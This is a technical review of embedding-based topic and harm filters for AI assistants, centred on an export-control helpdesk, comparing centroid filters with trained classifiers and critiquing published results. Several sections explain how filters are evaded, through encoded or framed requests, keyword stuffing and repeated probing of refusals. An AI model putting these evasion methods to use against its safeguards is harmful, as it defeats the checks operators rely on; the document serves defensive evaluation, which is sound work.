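The meaningless characters did little to hide the request, presumably because the rest of the text still determined most of the embedding. The filter caught the encoded prompts only because a separate program recognised and decoded them first. Without that step it caught 7%. An encoder can't capture the meaning of text that is still encoded, so the program must recognise the particular encoding and decode it before embedding. A topic filter has an advantage here, because an unreadable string is unlikely to resemble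 questions about lasers, so the filter should reject it even without decoding.

The framed requests are more worrying. Each is readable and most of its text is harmless, so its embedding lies near those of harmless prompts. Ahmed and colleagues propose lowering the threshold to 0.03, and report that this catches all 60 and refuses none of 2,000 harmless prompts.

That proposal rests on figures that contradict each other. The highest score of any harmless test prompt was supposedly 0.027. If so, the filter would have refused no harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.25, so all of its refusals would have been correct. But the paper reports that 95.2% were correct, which implies that about 5% of harmless prompts scored above 0.25. Most of the framed requests supposedly scored between 0.019 and 0.023, so a threshold of 0.03 would have missed them.

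Even if the detection rates are right, the lower threshold may well fail on new framed requests, because Ahmed and colleagues chose it after seeing how these 60 prompts scored. Detection dropped to 75% at 0.04 and to zero at 0.07, so only a narrow range of thresholds works even on these prompts.

### Recognising the collection instead of the harm

A separate problem with the high F1 scores is where the prompts came from. Ahmed and colleagues trained on 13,000 harmful prompts from a collection by the AI company Anthropic and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval. The test set they describe took its harmful prompts from three other collections but its harmless ones from AlpacaEval again, so recognising AlpacaEval's style would have been enough to score well. Nearly a third of the harmful test prompts were in Bengali, which made them even easier to tell apart from the harmless ones.

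The published scores may not even come from that test set. If h is the share of harmful prompts, r the refusal rate, p the share of refusals that are correct and A the accuracy, then

$$1 - A = h\left[(1-r) + r\left(\tfrac{1}{p}-1\right)\right].$$

For nearest neighbours, this becomes 0.088 = h × 0.173, so h is 0.51. The other six classifiers give the same value to within a percentage point. The pooled data was 51% harmful, while the test set in the description was 56% harmful. The scores most likely come from a random split of the pooled data, in which case the training and test prompts of both kinds came from the same collections.

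Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this can inflate a result, using 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. Some prompts were harmless, and others contained harmful requests or attempts to manipulate a model. A logistic regression classified them from the internal state of Llama 3.1 (8B) instead of a sentence embedding. Its ROC-AUC was 0.996 with a random split, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time and trained on the rest. With three other language models, the score fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

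Because 11 of the collections were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, the classifier could easily label their prompts by recognizing the collection rather than detecting harm. A second classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection 89% of the time. Sentence embeddings also contain information about the source. In Fomin's data, the average similarity between text embeddings was 0.635 within a collection and 0.545 across collections.

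Still, 0.912 is well above chance, so style explains only part of the performance. The trained classifier also remained 5.8 percentage points more accurate than a rule based on Mahalanobis distance on unfamiliar collections. But it can do much worse on a single collection than on average. With HarmBench held out, the classifier caught only 43% of that collection's harmful requests. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training data, and none came close to removing the drop.

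In *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, however, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) replaced a trained classifier with a distance rule. They had trained logistic regression on OpenAI embeddings to detect unsafe prompts in Arabic. It was right 96% of the time on development data, 80% of which was unsafe, but did much worse on the competition's final test, half of which was safe. The replacement rule measured the average distance to the five nearest unsafe examples and was right 85% of the time.

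The new balance of safe and unsafe prompts, which AlDahoul and Zaki blame, can't be the main cause of logistic regression's apparent drop in accuracy. On the development data, it caught 97% of unsafe prompts and accepted 88% of safe ones, and the same rates on a balanced test would give an accuracy of about 92.5%. If it really scored below the 85% of the distance rule that replaced it, the prompts themselves must have changed too. A plausible explanation is that the classifier had learned what the safe training prompts looked like, while the distance rule didn't use them and so was less affected by the change. The distance rule measured similarity to harmful examples, so its success doesn't support relying on similarity to allowed ones.

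### A harm filter in government use

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm filter that the Singapore government uses on its own AI platform. The filter sends each text to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and passes the resulting 3,072 numbers to a small neural network. One output indicates whether the text is safe, and others cover six kinds of harm, such as hate, self-harm and misconduct. Only the small network needs training.

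The training set had 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums that mix English with Malay, Chinese and local slang. Three LLMs, chosen because their judgements agreed best with those of six people, labelled the texts. On a public test of Singaporean English, the filter had an F1 score of 88.1%, against 69.6% for the best commercial or open alternative.

The choice of training data made more difference than anything else Tan and colleagues report. The same network averaged 80.3% when trained only on local comments, 45.3% when trained only on public English collections, and 81.5% when trained on both. A harm filter trained on public collections is therefore likely to miss forms of harm specific to the assistant's users, such as requests to mislabel a laser on a customs form, which few public collections are likely to contain.

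Fine-tuning a larger model gained little. In a pilot test, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard scored 82.1% on the internal test set, compared with 82.9% for the small network on fixed embeddings, although it did 4 points better on the public test. Another option, which needs less compute, is to retrain a small encoder so that its embeddings of safe and unsafe texts are farther apart, and then pass those embeddings to a classifier. Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, did this with a 67-million-parameter model and reached an F1 score of 0.89 on Aegis, equal to the best of the much larger models they listed. But the training and test prompts came from the same collection, so Fomin's warning applies.

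LionGuard 2 is used in government but has no published error rates from live traffic. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports production error rates for a different kind of filter, which runs a language model on each request. That filter wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of legitimate requests and wrongly allowed fewer than 2% of those it should have stopped. No comparable figures were found for a classifier on general-purpose embeddings, so the evidence for such filters still comes from benchmarks.

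### Using a topic filter and a harm filter together

An operator who wants to block both off-topic and harmful queries can compute one embedding per query and apply two separate rules to it. The topic rule refuses queries that are too far from export control. The harm rule, trained on labelled examples, checks the remaining queries for harmful requests. Keeping the rules separate lets the operator set a threshold for each and see which one caused a refusal.

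The harm rule needs harmful and harmless examples on the same subject. If its harmless examples are helpdesk questions and its harmful ones come from a public collection about weapons and fraud, it can separate them perfectly by topic without learning anything about smuggling. The SVM that Rzepka and colleagues trained had much the same problem, because all its accepted examples concerned export control and its refused ones came from a general safety test. It may be a good topic filter, but nothing in its training required it to recognise a harmful question about lasers.

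Matched questions are also the right way to test the rule. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for language models, with benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task. An operator could write similar sets about licences and customs forms, keep some of them out of training, and check whether the filter separates the versions of a single task.

Because harmful queries are rare, false refusals are the main problem. Suppose the topic filter passes 9,800 queries, 20 of which are harmful, and the harm filter catches 95% of harmful queries and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would catch 19 harmful queries and flag 489 legitimate ones, about 26 for each harmful query caught. This is why production systems start from a small acceptable rate of false alarms and then measure how much harm the filter catches at that rate, as *Do Safety Guardrails Need to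 Reason?* (2026) describes. Sending the 508 flagged queries to an LLM judge would avoid many of the false refusals, with only about a twentieth of the calls needed to judge all 9,800.

Some harmful requests will pass any filter because honest users send exactly the same words. A smuggler and an exporter can both ask which lasers need no licence, and identical questions have identical embeddings. Xiao (2026) argues in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* that AI agents face the same problem, since two identical transcripts can require different decisions if the users have different permissions. For such questions, the operator has to check who is asking or decide what the assistant may tell everyone.

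## What happens when on-topic words are added to an off-topic request?

Adding a few on-topic words to an off-topic request, known as keyword stuffing, often gets it past an embedding filter. Whether a centroid filter or a trained classifier resists this better depends largely on the encoder. Rzepka and colleagues tested this by putting up to five export-control terms in front of questions that their helpdesk should refuse. With one encoder and five added terms, the centroid filter refused every question in the larger of two test sets, while the SVM, a trained classifier, refused about half. With each of the other four encoders, the SVM refused more of that set than the centroid filter did, in one case more than seven times as many.

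### The export-control experiment

The 86 on-topic examples are short questions that an expert wrote based on experience advising academic researchers. The 86 refused examples are a random sample from the Japanese Safety Boundary Test (黒澤, 高山 and colleagues, 2025, *大規模言語モデルのための日本語安全性境界テスト*), a set of paired questions for testing whether language models refuse too much. Each pair has an unsafe question and a similar but harmless one, such as how to rob a bank and how to rob a bank in a video game.

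Rzepka and colleagues tested the filters on the 34 questions left over from that set and on 336 questions from another Japanese collection. The second collection, described in *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025), has six test questions for each of 56 kinds of risk. People wrote them as plain requests, without tricks to get around a model's safeguards. Rzepka and colleagues chose sensitive questions because they expected them to be closer to export control than small talk is, and so harder to filter.

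The added terms came from a 360-page booklet of trade-control vocabulary, which yielded 6,582 terms. For each test question, the researchers drew between one and five at random and put them at the front. The question about ADHD might then begin with "laser oscillator, carbon fibre". This table gives the refusal rates on the 336 questions, in percent:

| Encoder | Rule | 1 term | 2 terms | 3 terms | 4 terms | 5 terms |
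|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT (Japanese and English) | Centroid | 78.0 | 57.7 | 38.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| | SVM | 89.3 | 81.3 | 73.5 | 65.2 | 56.6 |
| BERT (Japanese only) | Centroid | 71.4 | 63.4 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| | SVM | 96.4 | 91.4 | 84.2 | 75.6 | 64.3 |
| multilingual-e5 | Centroid | 55.1 | 27.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 8.9 |
| | SVM | 98.2 | 92.9 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 68.5 |
| bge-m3 | Centroid | 71.4 | 55.7 | 45.2 | 33.9 | 28.6 |
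| | SVM | 97.0 | 92.9 | 85.4 | 78.3 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 2 | Centroid | 98.5 | 99.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | SVM | 98.2 | 90.5 | 81.9 | 65.5 | 51.5 |

Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid filter is significantly more robust to keyword stuffing than the SVM. This holds with Gemma 2, an encoder built on a large language model. Across both test sets, the centroid filter did better than the SVM in 12 of 50 comparisons. Ten of those were with Gemma 2, and the other two were with the Japanese BERT on the set of 34 questions. When five terms were added to those questions, the centroid filter refused 24 and the SVM refused 17.

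With Gemma 2 and one added term, the centroid filter and the SVM perform almost equally, refusing 331 and 330 of the 336 questions. With five terms, Gemma 2 gives both the best centroid filter and the worst SVM in the table. Gemma 2 took about ten times as long as Sentence-BERT on the researchers' laptop, and an operator who can't run it would do better with an SVM. But even the best SVM, which used bge-m3, let through 100 of the 336 questions when they had five added terms.

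### How stuffing moves a query

The toy example, whose four numbers measure question form, export control, cooking and medicine, can produce both outcomes. "Could you tell me how long to boil an egg?" has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0). Suppose that stuffing adds t times a pure export-control vector, (0, 1, 0, 0), after which the encoder scales the result to length 1:

$$q(t) = \frac{(0.8,\; t,\; 0.6,\; 0)}{\sqrt{1+t^2}}.$$

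The trained classifier has the weights (0, 1, −1, 0) and a cut-off of 0, so its score is (t − 0.6)/√(1 + t²). It accepts the egg question once t exceeds 0.6, and more stuffing never changes that verdict back. The centroid filter's score is

$$S(t) = \frac{0.8+t}{\sqrt{2(1+t^2)}}.$$

This score rises at first and then falls:

| Amount of stuffing, t | Classifier's score | Classifier | Centroid score | Centroid, threshold 0.778 | Centroid, threshold 0.95 |
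|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | refused | 0.566 | refused | refused |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | refused | 0.822 | accepted | refused |
| 1 | 0.28 | accepted | 0.900 | accepted | refused |
| 1.25 | 0.41 | accepted | 0.906 | accepted | refused |
| 3 | 0.76 | accepted | 0.850 | accepted | refused |
| 8 | 0.92 | accepted | 0.772 | refused | refused |

The centroid contains question form and export control in equal parts, so a question about export control matches it best. Adding a few export-control terms to the egg question makes it resemble such a question and raises its score. Adding too many turns the text into little more than a list of terms, and the score falls towards 0.707, the score for a bare list.

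At the threshold of 0.778, the centroid filter accepts the egg question when t is between about 0.38 and 7.2. It therefore takes less stuffing to get the question past the centroid filter than past the classifier, as happened with four of the five encoders. But the centroid score never exceeds 0.906, because the question is still partly about cooking. A threshold of 0.95 would refuse the question however much stuffing is added and still accept both on-topic examples, which score 0.990. This could be what happened with Gemma 2.

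The operator can't fix this by raising the classifier's cut-off. The two genuine laser questions score 0.6 and 0.8, and an egg question padded with export-control terms scores higher than both once t passes about 3.6. Any cut-off high enough to block the egg question would then block the laser questions too. Question form adds nothing to the classifier's score, so adding export-control terms always raises it.

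There is a simple formula for the highest centroid score that stuffing can reach. Let x be the original query's similarity to the centroid and y the similarity of the added text. If the query and the added text have nothing in common, the maximum is

$$\sqrt{x^2+y^2}.$$

In the toy example, x² is 0.32 and y² is 0.5, so √(x² + y²) is √0.82, or about 0.906. An operator could estimate x and y by embedding some off-topic questions and some bare lists of on-topic terms. If √(x² + y²) is above the threshold, some mixture of question and terms will probably get through.

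### Do real encoders add like this?

The toy example assumes that the embedding of a combined text is close to a weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) tested this on documents of several sentences in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*. The best weighted sum of the sentence embeddings explained an average of 87.6% of the variation in the document's embedding, ranging from 75% to 99% depending on the encoder and the collection. They fitted the weights to each document separately, so the match is somewhat closer than it would be with weights chosen in advance.

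How well the sum of two words' embeddings represents a compound such as "bookstore" depends on the encoder. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) compared this sum with the embedding of the whole compound. In three recent commercial encoders, the sum matched its own compound much better than random compounds matched each other. The separation between those two sets of similarities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.82 for the recent encoders and 0.29 for BERT. BERT's sums had a high cosine similarity to their compounds, 0.89, but random compounds were almost as similar to each other. The toy example may therefore describe recent encoders better than the older BERT models in the export-control study.

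Added text also tends to change an embedding more when it comes first. Lee and colleagues inserted filler amounting to about a fifth of a document and tested encoders of the same general design as bge-m3. On average, similarity to the original fell to 0.885 with the filler at the start, but only to 0.963 with it at the end. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found the same tendency in most of the encoders it tested. With text-embedding-3-large, the opening of a text had a similarity of 0.87 to the whole, compared with 0.73 for the end. Rzepka and colleagues always put the terms first, which is probably the harder case for most encoders.

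Gemma 2 may be an exception. According to tomaarsen's *Integrate with Sentence Transformers*, a set of configuration files and usage notes for this encoder, its embedding comes from the last token of the text. When the terms come first, that token is part of the off-topic question. But the terms still affected the embedding, since adding five of them got almost half of the questions past the SVM.

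### Is the centroid a "purity filter"?

Rzepka and colleagues offer a different explanation. They call the centroid a "purity filter" because its examples form a tight group around one specialised subject. They think any added text, even on-topic text, makes a query less focused and moves it away from the centre of that group.

This would explain why the centroid filter with Gemma 2 refused slightly more questions as the number of terms grew, from 331 to 333 and then all 336. It doesn't explain the results with the other encoders. If dilution always pushed queries away from the mean, adding terms should not have cut the refusal rate with multilingual-e5 from 55% to 9%.

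Geometry also makes it unlikely that the first on-topic term pushes an off-topic question away. A small addition raises the centroid score whenever

$$a\cdot c > (q\cdot c)(q\cdot a),$$

where q is the query, a the added text and c the centroid, all scaled to length 1. An off-topic question has low similarity to both the centroid and the terms, so the right-hand side is small. Export-control terms should easily exceed it. The stuffed questions probably did move closer to the centroid with Gemma 2, but not close enough to reach the threshold.

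The two explanations predict different scores. If the purity account is right, the average score of the off-topic questions should fall from the first added term onwards. In the toy example, it rises, peaks and then falls. The Japanese BERT's refusal rate fell from 71% to 57% and then rose to 58%, which looks like the second pattern, although the final rise amounts to six questions. Rzepka and colleagues report only refusal rates, not the scores that would show which explanation is right.

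### Why multilingual-e5 did so badly

Part of the difference between encoders may come from the component that all embeddings from one encoder share. When an encoder averages several unrelated texts, their individual parts partly cancel and the shared part stays, which makes the mixture more generic. The mean of 86 different questions is fairly generic for the same reason, so the mixture becomes more similar to it.

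Suppose the common part has a squared length of 0.64 and the individual parts of the on-topic questions have an average similarity of 0.25. An average on-topic question then scores 0.854 against the centroid, and an unrelated question scores 0.749. A mixture of six texts unrelated to export control and to each other scores 0.895, higher than the average on-topic question. Without the common part, the unrelated question and the mixture would both score 0.

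This effect would not help a query get past a classifier whose weights come from the difference between accepted and refused examples, because the subtraction removes the part they share. That matches the results for multilingual-e5, where the SVM refused 68.5% of the off-topic questions with five added terms and the centroid filter refused 8.9%. The Hugging Face model card *multilingual e5 base*, for a smaller relative of the study's encoder, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual range of cosine similarities. In tomaarsen's example for Gemma 2, by contrast, two mismatched pairs of texts have similarities of 0.016 and −0.003.

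Nobody has tested this explanation on the export-control data, and with so few encoders the match could be a coincidence. A narrow range of scores can't be the whole problem, because Rzepka and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each encoder. An easy test would be to subtract the average embedding of a broad sample of texts from each embedding. If the part the embeddings share is causing the problem, the centroid filter with multilingual-e5 should improve a great deal.

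### What the refusal rates leave out

The study's biggest gap is that every test question deserved a refusal, so the results don't show how often either rule refuses legitimate questions. The centroid filter with Gemma 2 accepted five of the questions with one added term, so it didn't refuse everything, but it may still have been too strict for real users. A fair comparison would set both rules to refuse the same share of legitimate questions and then count the off-topic questions each one accepts. Without that, it's unclear how much of the centroid filter's success with Gemma 2 comes from a strict threshold, or how much of its failure with the other encoders comes from a lenient one.

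Stuffing is a serious concern because the threshold is chosen for its accuracy on the training examples, and several values can tie for the highest. In the toy example, 0.6 and 0.95 both give perfect accuracy, but at 0.6 the filter accepts the egg question with almost any amount of stuffing, and at 0.95 it always refuses the question. If the real examples separate as cleanly with Gemma 2, the rule for breaking ties could determine whether the filter resists stuffing.

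A strict filter is risky because the on-topic examples are so uniform. They come from a 2022 collection in which many questions follow a single pattern, such as "What kind of satellites are regulated?" and "What kind of submersibles are regulated?". In *Expanding Export Control-related Data for Expert System*, Obayashi and Rzepka (2022) note that the questions reflect one expert's experience and that the most frequent term in them is "fiber", which they attribute to chance. They also found that researchers often use different words from the regulations, such as "drone" where the law has "unmanned aerial vehicle". A filter that accepts only close matches could refuse an on-topic question because of its wording.

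Obayashi and Rzepka also describe 548 longer questions and answers from official guidance on export control. Running those questions through both filters would have given at least a rough rate of false refusals on questions written in a different style from the training examples.

The study also has no results for the Japanese questions with zero added terms, so we can't calculate the effect of the first term or the total effect of stuffing. The centroid filter with multilingual-e5 refused 55% of the questions with one added term, but it may have refused nearly all of the plain questions or only two thirds of them. The decline in refusals from one term to five is still solid evidence that stuffing works.

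The smaller test set has too few questions to support precise claims. A perfect score on its 34 questions is compatible with a miss rate of about 8%, because a filter with that miss rate would still refuse all 34 about one time in 17. Gemma 2's five perfect scores don't count as 170 independent trials, because they reuse the same 34 questions. A perfect score on the 336 questions is much stronger evidence, compatible with a miss rate of only up to about 0.9% for questions and terms of the same kind.

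The 34 test questions are also less independent of the training data than they seem. Together with the 86 training questions they add up to 120, the number 黒澤 and colleagues used in their own evaluation, and those 120 form 60 matched pairs. If Rzepka and colleagues split them at random, about 25 of the 34 test questions would be paired with a similar question in the training set. This doesn't seem to have helped the SVM much, since the SVM usually did at least as well on the larger set, which has no such pairs.

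### Refusing questions in English

Rzepka and colleagues also translated the 34 questions into English with the translation service DeepL, checked the translations by hand and ran them through the filters built from Japanese examples. They added no terms this time. These are the numbers of questions refused:

| Encoder | Centroid | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT (Japanese and English) | 27 of 34 | 33 of 34 |
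| BERT (Japanese only) | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| multilingual-e5 | 34 of 34 | 33 of 34 |
| bge-m3 | 28 of 34 | 33 of 34 |
| Gemma 2 | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |

The perfect scores don't show that the filters carry over from Japanese to English, though the paper takes them as evidence of this. The test contained no on-topic questions in English, so a filter that refused every English sentence would also score 34 out of 34.

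The Japanese-only BERT suggests that this is a real possibility, because it had perfect scores with both rules even though it was not trained to represent English. Rzepka and colleagues remark that a perfect score is more natural for this encoder, which is true if English text looks unlike the Japanese examples. In that case the filter works as a language detector and would turn away a researcher who asked about lasers in English.

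To show transfer to English, a filter would have to accept the English question "What kind of satellites are regulated?" as well as refuse the one about ADHD. Obayashi and Rzepka had already published English translations of a dozen on-topic questions, which would be enough for a first check.

The failures are also hard to interpret. The centroid filter with bge-m3 let through six of the English questions and seven of the Japanese questions with one added term. Without results for the Japanese questions without added terms, we can't tell whether English caused any of the six misses.

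*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) describes a broader test, with four languages, three encoders and four collections of safety prompts. Its filter flags queries that closely match a fixed list of English jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. An encoder that places other languages far from English would make this filter miss jailbreaks in those languages, which would lower the detection rate. In a filter that uses a list of allowed examples, the same weakness improves the refusal rate, so it remains hidden unless the test includes legitimate questions.

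### What the attacker knows

How well a filter works against deliberate evasion depends on what the user knows about it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send it queries. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For a topic filter, four levels of knowledge are useful:

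| The user | Evidence from the export-control study |
|---|---|
| doesn't know that there is a filter | None in Japanese, because every test question had at least one added term |
| guesses that on-topic words will help | The stuffing test, with random terms |
| can try many versions and see which ones pass | None |
| knows the encoder | None |

A classifier whose off-topic training examples are all plain questions learns to tell export-control questions from ordinary requests, but its training doesn't prepare it for a text that is both. A centroid filter with a strict threshold also gives some protection against users who add on-topic words, as long as those words don't make the whole request resemble the allowed questions. A more careful user could rewrite the request in the language of the subject. Lei and colleagues used a language model to do this when they disguised exam questions as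 an assistant's normal business. Rzepka and colleagues did not test this kind of rewriting.

Users already know the subject of a public helpdesk because the operator advertises it. Fewer users know the 6,582 official terms, but they can copy a few from the regulations. Adding random terms is still a fairly weak attack, because the terms may not fit the question or each other.

Spam filters have faced the same problem. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek studied what happened when spammers added innocent words to their messages, using two filters trained on Hotmail e-mail from before May 2004. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, but adding 150 or fewer well-chosen words got half of the blocked spam past either filter. When the sender could send test messages and see the verdicts, 30 words were enough. Those filters counted words instead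 of using embeddings, so the numbers don't carry over, but random words would probably still work worst and words chosen by testing the filter would probably still work best. Testing a filter with random additions is therefore a poor way to predict how it will handle users who can learn from its refusals.

A public chatbot usually gives that kind of feedback, because a refusal looks different from an answer. Someone who can keep trying needs only one version to pass, so a miss rate of 1% per attempt offers less protection than it seems. Limiting the number of refused requests per user would help, whichever rule the filter uses. Users who know the encoder can craft text that can mislead either rule. NIST also points out that no widely used machine-learning algorithm has a proof of security comparable to those in cryptography, and that most defences are supported only by experiments.

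### Training on stuffed examples

Rzepka and colleagues propose adding off-topic questions stuffed with on-topic words to the SVM's refused examples. Results from spam filtering give some reason to think this might help. Lowd and Meek explain that random words counted against a message because many spammers had already used them, so the training data contained plenty of spam with random words.

This works in the toy example, but it also lets through a different off-topic question. Suppose the operator adds one stuffed egg question to the refused examples, with t = 1 and embedding (0.57, 0.71, 0.42, 0). The SVM's weights change from (0, 1, −1, 0) to about (0.15, 0.15, −1, 0), and its cut-off becomes −0.01. The egg question now needs a t of about 3 to get through, up from 0.6. But the plain question about ADHD, at (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), scores 0.12 and is accepted. Export-control vocabulary no longer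 separates the classes well, so the SVM relies mostly on the absence of cooking.

Training on more off-topic subjects gradually fixes this. Suppose each subject contributes two plain questions, like the egg questions, and one stuffed question with t = 1. The next table shows how the SVM treats a subject it has never seen and the legitimate search phrase "laser oscillator licence", at (0, 1, 0, 0).

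| Off-topic subjects in training | Plain question, new subject | Stuffed question, new subject | "laser oscillator licence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 3 | refused | accepted | accepted |
| 5 | refused | accepted | refused |
| 23 | refused | refused | refused |

The SVM makes two mistakes in this table with one subject and one mistake with three. It refuses stuffed questions on a new subject only with 23 subjects, and by then it also refuses the search phrase. These numbers apply only to this example, but the conflict is likely real, because a list of terms followed by an unrelated question resembles a terse, legitimate query. The operator should therefore add search phrases to the accepted examples, along with legitimate questions that have extra terms in front. Otherwise the classifier may learn to refuse any string of technical terms.

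As the number of subjects grows, the weight on each one shrinks, and the SVM's direction approaches (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the centroid's direction. The cut-off approaches a cosine similarity of 0.945, midway between the stuffed questions at 0.900 and the genuine ones at 0.990. Training on enough varied stuffed examples thus turns the SVM into a centroid filter with a strict threshold.

An operator can achieve the same result more directly by using the stuffed questions to choose the centroid filter's threshold. In the toy example, a single stuffed egg question is enough, since the midpoint between its score and those of the genuine questions is again 0.945. Rzepka and colleagues suggest stuffed examples only for the trained classifier, but their centroid threshold also depends on refused examples, none of which were stuffed. If some had been, the procedure would have had to choose a threshold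 that blocks them, if one exists. With multilingual-e5, there may be no threshold that blocks them and still lets most legitimate questions through.

Whichever rule the operator chooses, the test should use on-topic terms and off-topic subjects that were absent from training. Otherwise, a classifier could do well by memorising which terms appeared in the stuffed examples.

### Combining the rules or bending the boundary

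Another proposal is to remove the questions the SVM confidently classifies as off-topic, then apply the centroid filter to the rest. A question passes only if both rules accept it. With their current thresholds, the combination would refuse at least as many questions as the better rule alone and at most the sum of the two. For multilingual-e5 with five terms, that is between 68% and 77% of the larger set, so the centroid filter could add at most nine percentage points. With Gemma 2, the centroid filter already refuses everything by itself. The combination looks most promising with bge-m3, where it could refuse between 70% and 99% of questions, depending on whether the two rules miss the same ones. It would also wrongly refuse any on-topic question that either rule wrongly refuses.

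The non-linear kernels that Rzepka and colleagues also suggest wouldn't stop the stuffed egg question by themselves. At t = 1, its similarity is 0.88 and 0.91 to the two laser questions but 0.71 and 0.68 to the two plain egg questions, so an SVM with a radial kernel would accept it. A curved boundary could help once the refused examples include stuffed questions, because it can exclude the region around them while still accepting search phrases on the other side.

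## How much data does each method need, and how is it kept working?

A few dozen on-topic questions can be enough for a centroid filter. A trained classifier usually needs more examples, including questions the assistant should refuse. With either method, the operator needs additional labelled questions to choose the threshold, and has to recompute the centroid or retrain the classifier whenever the encoder changes.

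### Why a mean is cheap to estimate

Suppose two random on-topic questions have an average similarity of 0.6. If m is the true mean of all such questions, then ‖m‖² = 0.6, and the mean C of N examples misses it by an average squared distance of

$$\frac{1-\lVert m\rVert^2}{N} = \frac{0.4}{N}.$$

This formula doesn't include the number of dimensions in the embedding. The centroid typically points about 14° away from the true mean with 10 examples, 9° with 25, 5° with 86 and 2° with 400. This assumes that the examples are a random sample of what users ask. If one expert wrote them all, the centroid may be much further off, and more questions from the same expert won't fix it.

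A classifier's boundary is harder to estimate than a centroid. With 768 numbers per embedding, a plane can almost always separate 172 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that a linear classifier will work on new queries.

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) is the classic comparison of the two types, using naive Bayes as the generative classifier and logistic regression as the discriminative one. A generative classifier describes each class and derives the boundary from the descriptions, whereas a discriminative one fits the boundary directly. On continuous data, the paper's version of naive Bayes computes the mean of each class and one variance per position, which makes it a two-centroid filter that gives noisy positions less weight.

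With unlimited data, logistic regression makes at most as many errors as naive Bayes. But it may need a number of examples proportional to the number of positions, n, while naive Bayes can come close to its own best accuracy with a number proportional to log n. The reason is that every example helps to estimate the mean at every position. If the values lie between 0 and 1, the chance that any of the n estimated means is off by more than ε, after N examples of a class, is at most

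$$2n\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 N}.$$

For ε = 0.1, 482 examples are enough to keep this chance below 5% when the embedding has 384 positions, and 517 are enough when it has 768. Doubling the embedding's length therefore adds only 7% to the number of examples. The result also requires that a reasonable share of the positions carry information about the class.

On 15 small datasets, naive Bayes usually did better with few examples, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it with more. Naive Bayes has this early advantage because it estimates only means and individual variances. Ng and Jordan point out that the advantage largely disappears if the generative method has to estimate a full covariance matrix, as linear discriminant analysis does. They also left out regularisation, which can make logistic regression behave like a difference of means and so reduce the data it needs.

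Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, using the output of pre-trained models that they left unchanged, as an embedding filter does with its encoder. Naive Bayes approached its final accuracy faster than logistic regression in every experiment. However, the models processed images, and the pattern in which naive Bayes leads at first and logistic regression later overtakes it appeared only when the pre-training had used labels.

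### Centroids and classifiers at the same number of labels

In their work on predicting correct answers from a language model's internal state, Cho and colleagues also varied the number of labels. The results don't concern topic filtering. The table gives the ROC-AUC for the model Qwen2-7B:

| Labelled answers | Two centroids | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.636 |
| 25 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
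| 50 | 0.827 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 0.893 | 0.878 |
| 400 | 0.907 | 0.894 |

The centroids matched logistic regression up to 100 labels and were slightly ahead after that, whereas in Ng and Jordan's experiments the simpler method led with few labels and lost its lead as more were added. A likely reason for the difference is that both methods received only 8 numbers per answer instead of 3,584, because an earlier step had used the same labels to find the most informative directions. With 8 numbers, even logistic regression needs little data. Without that step, and with the full training data, the difference of means reached 0.842 on this model and a linear classifier reached 0.916.

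The variety of the training examples mattered more than the method. Training a classifier on one collection of questions and testing it on others gave average ROC-AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 for five instruction-tuned models. Training on several collections raised this to 0.73 to 0.91.

### Starting with a hundred real questions

Maksymenko, Kryvoshein and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Conversation Routing in Chatbot Systems Based on Large Language Models*, worked on a chatbot for an online wine shop that had not yet launched. They expanded 119 example messages into a test set of 2,876. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 1,255 messages in the style of a wine novice, a regular customer or an expert, and an LLM added spelling, grammar or punctuation mistakes to about a fifth of these. Another 618 general questions about wine came from the web, and 884 off-topic questions came from SQuAD, a public collection of questions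 on many subjects.

Synthetic messages can cover phrasings that a small real sample lacks, but they also contain patterns typical of the model that generated them. Only 7 of the 304 small-talk messages were real, so accuracy on small talk mostly measures how well a filter recognises small talk written by Gemini. The same concern applies to the GPT-4o pairs that Chua and colleagues used.

An operator with a hundred real questions could build the centroid from half of them and use the rest to choose the threshold. By the formula above, building from 50 questions instead of 100 raises the typical error in the centroid's direction only from about 5° to 7°. Synthetic questions can then fill gaps in the set used to build the centroid, while the threshold is still chosen using only real questions.

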